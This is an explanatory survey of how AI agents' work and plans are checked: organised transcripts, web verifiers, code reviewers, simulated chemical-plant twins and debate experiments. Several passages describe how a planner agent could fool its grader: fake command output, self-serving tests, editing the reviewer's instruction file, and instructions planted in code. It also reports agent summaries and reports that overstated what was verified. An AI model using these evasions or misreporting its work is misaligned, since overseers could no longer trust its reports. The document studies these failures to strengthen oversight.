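A fairer comparison of views would keep the agent, the grading model and the proposed actions the same. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an October study of approval systems for coding agents, partly does this. It gives every system the same agent model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and most of the systems differ only in the approval step. Auto mode runs inside Claude Code with Anthropic's rules and instructions, but with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna as the classifier. Replacing the model makes it easier to assess Anthropic's design separately from its models, but the error rates may differ from those of the product people use.

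## Agent records organised by a third party

Codex shortens long transcripts to fit its reviewer's size limit, but a grader can also miss evidence in a record that does fit. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave models 100 real coding sessions and asked them to find the agent's decision that the user most needed to check. On average, three of the models cited a correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third. Long sessions may also involve harder decisions, so length may not explain the whole drop.

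If the planner writes the shorter version, the grader is again reading the planner's account. This can happen by accident when a session grows too long for the model's memory. Claude Code and Codex then have the agent summarise its own work, after which they drop most of the history and continue from the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) describes an agent whose summary turned a rejection into an approval requirement that appeared nowhere in the record. A third party therefore needs the log from before the agent condensed it.

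### Sorting a record without a language model

Sun and colleagues' method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (October 2026), is a program that rearranges the record by fixed rules and writes no prose of its own. The whole process is

G = F(X),  V = P(G, Q),  Ŷ = M(Q, V)

where X is the record, Q the task requirements, G the graph, V the grader's view and Ŷ the grader's findings. Only M, the grader, is a language model.

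The program first cuts the record into pieces of evidence. In a coding session, a piece is either one paragraph of an agent's message or one tool call together with its result. Each piece keeps its original wording, an identifier and its position in the log. The program then groups the pieces that belong to the same activity into a behaviour, which consists of a demand, the actions taken and the agent's response. It groups them using links already in the log, such as which result came from which call, without interpreting the text. Finally, it groups behaviours by task and links tasks that follow or explicitly refer to one another.

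The program can also organise the code itself into behaviours, each made up of a result, such as a returned value, and the conditions and operations that produce it. The grader chooses files from a list ranked by how well they match the task document. The program returns the functions that the document mentions, along with any function that calls them, is called by them or exchanges data with them.

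### One decision on its way to the grader

One of Sun and colleagues' examples is an agent that deletes saved data while cleaning up old sessions, although the user wanted to keep that data. With invented details, the log might contain these entries:

| Position in the log | What the entry contains | Place in the grader's view |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | A request to close idle sessions and keep saved work | Cleanup task, demand |
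| 13–19 | Repairs to an unrelated test | Another task |
| 20 | An edit that makes the cleanup function delete the whole session folder, and confirmation that the file changed | Cleanup task, action |
| 21–33 | More work on the test | Another task |
| 34 | A statement that cleanup now works | Cleanup task, response |

In the original log, the request and the closing statement are 22 entries apart. In the organised view, the grader reads entries 12, 20 and 34 together, each with its original text and position. The grader has to detect that the edit conflicts with the request, because the program doesn't flag it. The grader also has to name the decision and its consequence, state what the user should confirm, and cite entry 20.

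The view still shows the agent's statement, but as a response beside the action it describes. The grader's instructions also require it to distinguish an attempt from a success. The program omits only the opening system text and user messages that led to no activity, so it hardly shortens a session, and any benefit must come mainly from how it arranges the rest. For code, by contrast, the program selects what to show.

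### Eight models on three tests

Sun and colleagues' benchmark has three subsets of 100 examples each. In the subset on unstated requirements, they deleted 484 requirements from software projects' task documents and left the code unchanged. The grader had to find behaviour in the code that the document no longer specified, such as how to score unanswered questions. In the subset on silently changed behaviour, they altered each project in five places, for example by replacing an exact match with a looser comparison of meaning. The projects' own tests still passed. The third subset consists of real user sessions that stop just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The grader had to identify the decision behind the objection.

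The table gives averages over the eight models, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Subset | Finding the evidence: original context | Finding the evidence: organised view | Understanding the decision: original context | Understanding the decision: organised view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirements | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Silently changed behaviour | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Real user sessions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

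A program scored the evidence by comparing line numbers or identifiers, and two language models scored the understanding. The organised view helped most with finding changed code. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changes rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining them stayed at 0.60. In the user sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 cited correct evidence in 60 sessions instead of 48, and its score for understanding the decision rose from 0.38 to 0.48.

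To check that the grader wasn't just flagging more of everything, as in the code-review experiments, Sun and colleagues tested three models on each subset, using 50 examples that contained a decision worth checking and 50 that didn't. With the organised view, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the user sessions that deserved a flag, up from 46%, and its false rejections fell from 36% to 16%. Detection improved in all nine combinations of model and subset, and false rejections fell in eight, which is good evidence that the models got better at telling the two kinds of example apart.

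#### Where the organised view did not help

Across all nine measures and eight models, the organised view scored higher in 67 of 72 comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. With it, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did slightly worse on unstated requirements (0.372 against 0.376), and GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly worse at understanding the decision in user sessions (0.508 against 0.513). These losses are small enough to be chance, as are some of the gains. For instance, GPT-5.6 Luna's improvement in finding evidence in the user sessions amounts to four sessions out of 100.

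Luna still flagged 84% of the user sessions that needed no flag. On silently changed code, its false rejection rate rose from 52% to 58%, while its detection rate rose only from 84% to 86%.

The grader had the right evidence when it made most of the remaining errors. This was true of every failure that Sun and colleagues examined in the user sessions, and of roughly 70% to 80% of those in the two code subsets. In another 10% to 24% of the code failures, the grader chose the right file but the program left out the relevant passage.

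Structure alone isn't enough either. With RepoGraph, a simpler map of which functions call which, seven of the eight models did worse at finding unstated requirements than they did with the original context. When Sun and colleagues removed the grouping into functions and the links between functions from their own method, GLM-5.3's score on unstated requirements fell from 0.53 to 0.42, below the 0.48 it had reached without an organising program. The other two models they tested this way also fell below their original scores.

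A planner can also learn fixed rules and exploit them, a weakness the benchmark doesn't test. The program starts from functions that the task document mentions, so a planner could put a harmful change several links away from those functions. The grader might still find the change by searching the other files.

### Records without the agent's thoughts

In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler fixed record. Their method, TRACE, lists only the tool, input and output of each step. The grader uses this list to identify unnecessary steps and checks each of the agent's thoughts against what the list contained at that point.

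GPT-4.1 identified unnecessary steps with 81% accuracy when it read the full dialogue and 94% when it used TRACE. The small Llama 3.1 8B improved from 56% to 70% on the same task. At identifying unsupported thoughts, Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 90% to 95%, while o3-mini stayed at 95%.

The second test set had no written thoughts to remove. Four of the five graders changed by less than two points on it, while the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, gained 19. Removing the thoughts may therefore account for much of the benefit to larger models, but the two sets also differed in tasks and scoring.

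### Web pages described by a model

A language model can condense a record far more than these programs do, but it determines what the summary mentions and how it is worded. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which supplied some of the web runs in *Gaming the Judge*, allows a partial comparison. Lù and colleagues gave graders different views of the pages that web agents visited and compared their verdicts with experts' verdicts. The text structure in the table is a browser-generated outline of a page's buttons, links and labels.

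Precision is the share of passed runs that had really succeeded, and recall here is the share of successful runs that the grader passed.

| What the grader sees of the pages | Grader and design | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written account of page changes | Llama 3.3, NNetNav | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| Text structure of the final page | Llama 3.3, simplified | 67.7% | 79.0% |
| Model-written caption of the final screenshot | GPT-4o, AER | 67.7% | 71.9% |
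| Final screenshot | GPT-4o, AER | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Final screenshot | GPT-4o, simplified | 68.1% | 80.3% |
| Text structure of the final page | GPT-4o, simplified | 69.8% | 83.1% |

The account of page changes looks by far the worst, since nearly half the runs that its grader passed had failed. But the gap can't be attributed to the view alone, because the same model had different instructions when it did better with the text structure. In NNetNav it rated each run from 1 to 5, and a 4 counted as a pass, while in the simplified design it answered directly whether the run had succeeded.

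The two AER rows are a fairer test because they differ only in whether a caption or the screenshot is used. They show practically no effect, so a model-written description isn't necessarily worse than the image it describes. In the simplified design, all four models tested with both the text structure and the screenshot had recall 3 to 8 points higher with the text structure. Precision differed by at most 3 points, in both directions.

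More information didn't always help. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with the screenshot and 62.1% with both the screenshot and the text structure. With neither, it still reached 60.7%, because it was given the agent's actions and reasoning. All the graders in the simplified design received that reasoning, and Lù and colleagues didn't test them without it.

#### Newer web graders

More recent systems wrongly accept far fewer runs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one that writes its criteria before it sees the run. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the system relies on the screenshot.

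On 106 runs labelled by outside annotators, this system passed 8% of failed runs and rejected 31% of successful ones. With the same model, GPT-5.2, WebJudge, the rubric method from *Gaming the Judge*, passed 26% of failed runs and rejected 29% of successful ones. The improvement on failed runs is large, but it can't all be attributed to the choice of screenshots, because the criteria and scoring changed too.

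The criteria alone can affect how well a grader performs. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) limited every grader to ten screenshots and found that criteria fitted to the task raised average recall from 80.2% to 86.5%, with comparable precision.

Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 runs that the *AgentRewardBench* experts had labelled successful and, using a stricter definition of success, counted 8 as failures. The graders in the table would probably have even lower precision under that definition.

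### A false claim in a neutral summary

In the disk-space example, suppose the planner falsely writes that an off-site copy of the weekly backups finished yesterday. A summariser with no interest in the verdict reads the log and reports:

> The plan deletes 180 GB of weekly backups. An off-site copy from yesterday exists.

The grader now receives a false statement from a source it has reason to trust. Several conditions could make a summariser more neutral, but not all of them prevent this error.

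**The summariser should have no stake in the verdict.** JANUS showed that a summariser with a goal slants its wording, so the operator shouldn't let the planner's side instruct the summariser or reward it for approvals. The summariser in this example has no goal, but it relied on the planner's account, and making it more impartial wouldn't change that.

Rules written before a run keep anyone from deciding what to report after seeing how it went. *GenMem* (2026), a system that summarises runs for an agent's memory, forbids its summariser to invent tools or evidence and requires it to mark a run as low-evidence if it contains only a direct answer. But a badly chosen rule could make a false claim more prominent. If the summariser must state whether a copy of each deleted file exists, it might write "Copy: yes" without proof. The rule also has to say what counts as proof, such as a file listing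 from the off-site store, so that the summariser must write "Copy: none shown" when there is none.

The false sentence could link accurately to the planner's message, and an automatic check might approve it. *MEMOIR* (2026) asks a model whether the source entries support everything in a summary, and the planner's message does support the claim about the copy. *MEMOIR* also tells the model that this is "not a completeness check", so a summary that never mentioned the backups could pass too. A link helps if the grader can see that it leads to something the planner wrote and not to the result of a command.

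**No planner text passed through as fact.** This is the condition that stops the false claim. A summariser that follows it would write:

> The plan deletes 180 GB of weekly backups. The planner says that an off-site copy exists, but no command in the record checks for one.

Language models usually keep this kind of source label when they summarise records, but they sometimes drop it, which a program that copies each passage with its label can't do. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) examined 60 summaries of records in which an agent claimed an authorisation that nobody had verified. Two models checked the summaries and classed 10% to 13% as presenting the authorisation as fact. The share was 17% when summaries that only weakened the warning were included. One summary included an instruction to reset a chief executive's password "as per authorization".

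An operator could go further and withhold the planner's words from the summariser entirely. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), a model receives only the screenshots before and after an action and describes the change in a short phrase. Because it never receives the planner's claims, it can't repeat false ones. But it isn't given the task either, so in the Beppu hotel case it might write that the agent chose a check-in date without saying which.

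Labelling the planner's claims keeps more information than removing them, and the claims aren't always harmful. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) randomly varied whether graders of code changes saw the agent's final message and found no effect on false acceptances, though those graders could also read the code change itself.

Omissions also need to be labelled. *AJ-Bench* (2026) puts a warning where a long page outline has been cut off and instructs the grader not to assume anything about the missing part. A summariser could likewise state which parts of the log it left out.

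A label that separates messages from command results still fails if the planner gets its claim into a result, for example by running a script that prints "off-site copy complete". Even a genuine result can be misleading. In one of Sun and colleagues' case studies, Codex reported that a connection to an outside service worked because all four checks had passed. When Codex repeated the task with a review step based on the organised record, it found that the checks had used a saved response and never contacted the service, and it reported the live connection as unverified. For the backups, a grader would itself have to list the files in the off-site store rather than rely on the printed message.

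## Graders that test a plan themselves: a chemical plant and a code repository

A grader that lists the files in the off-site store doesn't have to rely on anyone's description of them. *OperAItor*, a November 2026 study from Imperial College London, extends this approach to plans that nobody has carried out yet. A language model proposes repairs for a fault in a simulated chemical plant, and some versions of the system test each proposal in a simulation before applying it to the plant.

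The plant turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and purifies the product in a distillation column. Controllers keep temperatures, pressures and liquid levels near their targets, and independent interlocks shut the plant down if a value goes too far out of range. When a pump or valve fails, the planner receives the current measurements, the alarms, a ranking of likely faults and a brief with possible remedies. It responds with up to three commands, such as starting a spare pump, reducing the feed or changing a controller's target. It can't override the interlocks.

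### Five ways to check a proposal

A program first checks that each command exists and that its numbers are within the allowed range. In the simplest setup, the system then applies the proposal without checking whether it would help.

Another arrangement adds a grader that reads the proposal, using a second call to the same language model. The grader receives much the same material as the planner and judges whether the plan addresses the suspected fault, moves the controls in the right direction and stays away from the safety limits. After a rejection, the planner can try again, up to four proposals in total. If none passes, the system changes nothing.

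A digital twin, a simulated copy of the plant, can replace the reading grader. A program then decides in four steps:

1. It copies the plant's current state, including any active faults.
2. It applies the proposed commands to the copy and simulates the next 30 minutes.
3. It accepts the plan if the signs of the fault disappear for at least two minutes and the plan neither crosses a safety limit nor sets off a new serious alarm.
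4. If no proposal achieves this, it compares the partial remedies with doing nothing. It applies the best one only if that improves on doing nothing, and the planner decides again ten minutes later.

The last two arrangements use a set of fixed rules called ADMIT. For each command, the planner has to cite evidence, name the hazard and list the procedural steps it checked. The evidence must come from the platform's ledger of measurements and alarms, not from a diagnosis written by a language model.

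One version of ADMIT stops there, and the other adds a 30-minute simulation. For a value s with an upper limit L and a normal level s₀, the remaining safety margin is

m = (L − s) / (L − s₀)

The column's pressure is normally 1.0 bar, and the plant shuts down at 1.35 bar. Suppose the pressure would peak at 1.14 bar if nobody acted, and that this is the value closest to its limit. The smallest margin is then (1.35 − 1.14)/(1.35 − 1.0), or 0.6. ADMIT rejects a plan that lowers the smallest margin by more than 0.2, so here it would reject a plan that lets the pressure peak above 1.21 bar.

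### How often the plant shut down

Without any agent, the plant shut down in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. The researchers ran each arrangement once per scenario. In one set of runs, GPT-5 nano could decide again every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the others, a model decided only when a fault appeared or when a serious new alarm or pump failure followed.

| Check | Shutdowns, GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | Seconds per decision | Shutdowns, GPT-5 nano, few decisions | Shutdowns, Qwen3 8B, few decisions | Shutdowns, Mistral 7B, few decisions | Shutdowns, Llama 3.2 3B, few decisions |
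|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 21 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Reading grader | 11 | 29 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 5 | 167 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 42 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 6 | 143 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

With repeated decisions, the reading grader did slightly worse than having no grader. It passed some proposals that led to shutdowns and rejected others that could have helped. A difference of two shutdowns may be chance, but the difference between 11 and 5 is less likely to be.

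In one scenario, the valve that releases hydrogen from the reactor gradually lost capacity, and the planner kept reducing the feed and changing the pressure target. These changes dealt with the visible fault, but the reading grader missed that they were slowly draining a drum beside the distillation column. The plant shut down about four hours into the run, after the valve had recovered. When the digital twin chose the remedy, the plant kept running.

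In another scenario, the drum leaked, and the planner without a grader lowered the drum's target liquid level. The controller then drew off more liquid, and the plant shut down after 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes without an agent. The twin instead selected a plan that reduced the feed and the flow out of the drum, which kept enough liquid in it until the leak ended.

A fuller description doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes. When the researchers gave the planner an operating manual and more information about how the plant behaves, the results didn't consistently improve. In several trials, the planner kept requesting more flow out of the draining drum, although it had the relevant readings.

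The checks made little difference for the three larger models in the runs with few decisions. This may be because a planner that acts less often has fewer chances to do harm, but the diagnosis and the feedback on rejected plans also differed between the two sets of runs.

The rules did as well as the twin in the repeated runs and took a quarter of the time, even though they predict nothing. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual tradeoff, in which rules take little computation and catch every violation somebody has written down, but can't predict how the plant's state will change. In *OperAItor* the rules may have helped mainly by improving the proposals. When a single pump failed, Llama did nothing if its plans went unchecked, but it started the spare within two and a half minutes if the rules checked them. The twin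 accepted the first proposal in only 3% of the repeated decisions and often selected a partial remedy instead, so it also did more than block bad plans. The table therefore compares whole setups and doesn't isolate the value of simulation.

#### The price of a simulation

The 100 runs of GPT-5 nano with few decisions cost a total of $1.58 in model fees, so time was a bigger constraint than money. Simulation took 117 of the 147 minutes that the twin arrangement spent on decisions in those runs.

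The researchers paused the plant while the grader worked, which a real operator can't do. After one kind of pump failure, the plant shuts down in about seven minutes. The monitoring system needed up to two minutes to confirm such a failure, and in the repeated runs, decisions with the twin took almost three more minutes on average.

### A reviewer that can search the code and run it

Software is easier to test than a chemical plant because a grader can run the real program. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a model that OpenAI trained to review proposed code changes and comment on likely bugs. (It is separate from Auto-review, which approves commands and rarely runs checks of its own.)

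Most earlier reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but a change can look correct and still break another file that relies on the old behaviour. OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code. People judged its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. The model caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the change. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further.

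Both measures improved with repository access, so it must have helped the model tell good code from bad, whereas the text above functions mainly changed how readily graders flagged code. OpenAI added the search and the ability to run code at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

#### Why it stays quiet when unsure

OpenAI chose a setting that misses some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. The value of a comment is roughly

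p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

where p is the probability that the comment is right, S is the cost it saves if it is, V is the cost of checking it and F is the damage from a false alarm. Suppose that a real bug would cost an hour, checking takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does damage worth another 20. The comment is then worth making only if p is above 37.5%. A correct remark about a typo that saves five minutes has negative value even at p = 1.

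No person reads the comments during training, so OpenAI uses automated checks that catch as many mistakes as possible and accepts more false alarms. These checks can also use extra information about the task, while a reviewer of real projects often has to guess what the developer wanted.

The makers of the review tool tuned it to hold back doubtful findings, so a review that reports no problems is weaker evidence that the code is sound. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat such a review as a guarantee.

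In use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written entirely by itself. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. These figures show that many comments were useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Codex also often helped make the corrections, so not every correction reflects a person's independent judgement.

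Reviewing code can take less computation than writing it. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs in a test set with a small fraction of the tokens that the coding agent had used, and more computation mainly reduced false alarms. But the set contained only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it probably lacked bugs that OpenAI's models tend to overlook. The same underlying model also writes and reviews the code, so it may miss its own mistakes. OpenAI watches for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks.

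### What counts as testing, and how much it helps

You and colleagues call such a grader an agentic judge. Instead of mapping a fixed view to a verdict, it works in a loop:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ),  oₜ = Ω(aₜ),  sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ),  ŷ = g(s_T)

Here s₀ is the plan and any initial context, a is a check that the grader chooses by its policy π, and o is the result of the check. The function u adds that result to the grader's information, and g gives the verdict ŷ after the last check. For the disk plan, a could be a request to list the files in the off-site store, and o would be that list. A fixed series of tests also qualifies, but several models that each score the same text and then vote do not, because none of them gets any information beyond that text.

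Tools don't help graders on every kind of task. You et al. compared five agentic graders with three that only reason about the text, on benchmarks that ask which of two answers is better. On RM-Bench, an agentic grader that can run code scored 84%, compared with 70% to 74% for the text-only graders, but the other four agentic graders scored only 50% to 67%. On JudgeBench, the best text-only grader scored 68% and the best agentic grader 67%. The graders used different underlying models, so the differences in score may not come from tools alone. Tools may also add little on these benchmarks because two finished answers often contain all the evidence a grader needs.

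*AJ-Bench* makes a fairer comparison by testing the same grader model with and without access to the environment. It replays each agent's actions to rebuild the files, database or office document the agent left, then lets the grader inspect them. It also includes research tasks, in which the grader can search the web.

| Grader | F1, reading only | F1, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59 | 72 |
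| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64 | 77 |

GPT-5 mini gained most on presentations, where its score rose from 45 to 76. On database tasks it rose only from 66 to 67, which is about what a grader would score by passing every run, because the set has roughly equal numbers of good and bad runs. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75 overall without tools, so GPT-5 mini's tools did not fully make up for its weaker judgement. Letting the grader take more steps improved the results, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help.

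*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how often graders pass failed runs. Its grader examines the phone or computer after an agent has finished, lists the task's requirements and looks for evidence of each one in files, databases and on the screen. On Android tasks it passed 7.7% of failed runs, compared with 15.4% for a grader that only looked at the agent's run, and it also passed more of the successful ones. On desktop tasks it passed 13.9% of failed runs, compared with 27.9%, but it also passed slightly fewer successful ones. The grader gave no verdict on about a fifth of the runs, and the researchers counted these as rejections, which lowers the share of failed runs it passed. A program that a model wrote for each task and ran once passed 16.9% of failed runs on Android and 25.9% on desktop, so access to the machine was not enough without follow-up checks.

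### What a simulation leaves out

*OperAItor*'s twin uses the same equations as the simulated plant and has access to its true state, including faults that the planner has to infer. A twin of a real plant would have neither advantage. Sharing equations also hides errors in them. Both the twin and the simulated plant leave out flooding, in which liquid backs up in the column, so a plan that would flood a real column could succeed in both.

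Even an accurate simulation can measure the wrong thing. Suppose a grader tries the disk plan on a copy of the server and checks the free space and the running services. The plan passes because losing the backups does no visible damage until somebody needs one. A longer simulation wouldn't help unless it included a disk failure.

A simulator's errors do more harm when it is used to choose among plans. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the plans are equally good and the simulator's errors follow a bell curve. The best-looking of two plans will be overrated by 0.56 standard deviations on average, the best of four by 1.03 and the best of 100 by 2.5. A planner that learns from the simulator's scores can do still more damage, because it can learn to exploit the same error every time.

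#### When a language model predicts the effects

Few tasks have a simulator, so some systems ask a language model to predict what an action will do. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this on digital office work and simulated household chores. A model predicted the consequences of each action, and a gate blocked the actions that looked dangerous.

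On the office tasks, safety scores rose by 3 to 10 points out of 100 for all four planners. On the chores, the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful rose for one planner and fell for the other three. The predictions multiplied token use by about six on the office tasks and three on the chores. They became less reliable further ahead. Because most actions are harmless, several predictors had high overall accuracy while missing many of the risks.

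The gate's benefit didn't depend on accurate predictions. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions for one planner with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points and its task completion fell by 10.5. Reversing the predictions gave a safety score of 90, but task completion dropped to 14. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, so a safety score alone can't show that a grader foresees harm.

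Trying each action in a separate copy of the environment didn't solve the problem either. The safety score was 84.7, compared to 85.1 using the model's predictions. Each trial showed what one action would do, but the planner could still break a rule at a later step.

### Files that the planner wrote

A grader that inspects a workspace still reads text the planner wrote there. Code comments can influence it, as sentences placed above functions influenced other code reviewers. A planner can also write tests that its own faulty code passes, so the grader sees a genuine "passed". To avoid this, the grader can write its own tests or run the ones that existed before the change.

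OpenAI lets developers adjust its reviewer by editing AGENTS.md, a file in the repository, for instance to ask for fewer comments. A planner with permission to edit the file could use it to make the review of its own work more lenient, so the reviewer should take its instructions from the version that existed before the planner's changes.

VeriCUA labels evidence by its source. The agent's closing message is "asserted" and can't confirm a requirement by itself, while a file that the grader opens can count as "attested". But a file can contain the planner's false claim, just as a script's output can, so the grader has to notice who wrote it. ADMIT's ledger is harder to corrupt because the platform fills it with readings from the plant and the planner can't write to it.

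Running the planner's code also exposes the grader to attack, since the code may change files or contain instructions aimed at the grader. You et al. recommend strict limits on what such graders can do. But those limits can also prevent useful tests. For example, a grader in a sandbox without network access can't check whether a program works with a live payment service.

### Plans that nobody can rehearse

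A grader can't try out a message to a customer, a new hiring policy or a five-year research programme and then undo the result. If no model predicts the effects well, a simulation adds little, and the grader has to rely on the description and whoever wrote it.

A grader can still test what the plan assumes about the present. Before approving the disk plan, it can check whether a second copy exists, whether the user asked for the deletion and whether anyone could reverse it. ADMIT's rules work similarly. Such checks can expose a false premise, but a plan with true premises can still have bad effects. For example, a hiring policy based on accurate figures may drive good applicants away.

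An operator can also approve a small, reversible part of the plan, measure what happens and then decide again, as the twin arrangement does ten minutes after a partial remedy. This works if harm appears early. In the hydrogen-valve scenario, the damage built up over hours, so a good result after ten minutes would have been misleading.

For the remaining plans, the grader must be able to hand the decision to a person instead of giving a verdict. In four of *OperAItor*'s scenarios, the column's condenser had lost most of its cooling, and none of the single actions the researchers tested kept the plant within its safety limits. Their reference policy, which could compare the simulated result of every action, escalated all four.

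## One advocate, two advocates or the source text: debate experiments

When nobody can test a plan, an operator can still let a second author contradict the first. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version of this, called debate, in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, a person or a model, decides which is right. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so debaters do best by telling the truth.

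Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. In the early experiments, the advocates had read a text that the judge had not. Judges answered the same kind of question after receiving nothing, one advocate's account, two opposing accounts or the text itself. This is close to a controlled test of whether it matters who supplies the description.

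### A story that the judge can't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) took its questions from science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. Readers with unlimited time answered these questions correctly, but most readers who had only 45 seconds with a story got them wrong. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and general knowledge rarely helped because the stories were fiction.

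In a debate, the two advocates write their opening statements at the same time and then take turns. A speech can have up to 750 characters, including 250 of quotations. The software highlights words copied exactly from the story, so the judge knows they are genuine. Everything else could be false, and a genuine quotation can still mislead out of context.

After each round, the judge states a probability for each answer and decides whether to continue. A judge who gives the right answer probability p, after extending the debate t times, scores

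log₂ p − 0.05t

The first term rewards honest probabilities, and the second makes the judge stop when another round would add too little. Each advocate's score is log₂ of the probability that the judge gives to that advocate's answer.

A consultant works under the same rules with twice the space per speech. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. If the consultant always defended the right answer, a judge could get every question right just by agreeing. With an even split, a judge who always agrees does no better than guessing, and the judge starts from the same position as in a debate. Michael and colleagues treat this as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model learns to sound right whether or not it is.

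### The early results

Michael and colleagues used people as advocates, most of them from New York University's debate team. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4 Turbo instead and picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each speech. They tested both human and AI judges.

| What the judge receives | Human advocates, human judges (2023) | AI advocates, human judges (2024) | AI advocates, AI judge (2024) |
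|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | about 50% | 60% | 48% |
| One advocate | 74% | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposed advocates | 84% | 88% | 76% |
| The story itself | 92.5% (estimate) | at least 89% (estimate) | 92.5% |

Human judges who read a debate came fairly close in accuracy to people who had read the story. The AI judge was about 17 points less accurate with a debate than with the story. For this judge, debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between seeing only the question and seeing the full story, while consultancy closed only 13%.

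A single advocate is more dangerous when it is more skilled. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 instead, it deceived the judge only 13% of the time, and judges were no more accurate with debate (78%) than with consultancy (80%). When Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Current models are probably much better than GPT-4 at defending a false answer, so the results for human consultants may better indicate what a planner can do today.

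Khan and colleagues also tested the advocates' quotations and arguments separately. The AI judge was much more accurate when it saw only the quotations than when it also saw the arguments, and it was least accurate with arguments alone. Much of the benefit of debate in these experiments therefore came from two opposed advocates searching the story for evidence, while their arguments mostly helped whichever side was wrong. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from its classifier's view for a similar reason.

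### Where debate did not help

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the advocates. In three of the tasks, the advocates had an article that the judge could not read. Five others, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge, had no hidden text, so a judge could also try to answer alone.

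| Judge | Hidden article: debate compared with the question only | No hidden text: debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of task, but every judge, including the weakest, did best when it could read the article itself. An operator who can give the grader the source should do that before setting up a debate.

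The last row shows what can happen when the advocates know no more than the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself, one of which always defended a wrong answer. On the ninth task, which used images that the judge and advocates could all see, debate made no clear difference compared with the judge answering alone.

### How often the single advocate is right

Ordinary planners are wrong less than half the time, so the 50% rule makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to estimate by how much. In the study, 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19, judged claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued from reference sources, either as a consultant or on both sides of a debate.

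| What the judge read | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant defending the truth | 62% | 84% |
| A consultant defending a falsehood | 61% | 37% |
| A debate | 63% | 70% |

If a consultant defends the truth with probability q, the judges' expected accuracy is 84q + 37(1 − q) percent, which equals the 70% achieved with debate when q is about 0.7. A consultant that defends the truth more often than that would lead to higher overall accuracy than debate. This assumes that judges react to each argument as they did in the study, although they would probably trust a reliable consultant more.

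Kenton and colleagues found this in practice when the advocate defended the answer it would have given anyway. On the tasks with a hidden article, it chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with a lone consultant than with a debate. But the consultant convinced judges just as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right. When the advocate faced an opponent, judges rejected many more of its wrong answers and accepted slightly fewer of its right ones.

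The second result matters more for approving plans. If 88% of plans are good, a grader that approves everything is right 88% of the time but stops no bad plans. Adding an opponent leads the grader to accept fewer bad plans and reject more good ones, which is a worthwhile tradeoff when a bad plan does serious harm.

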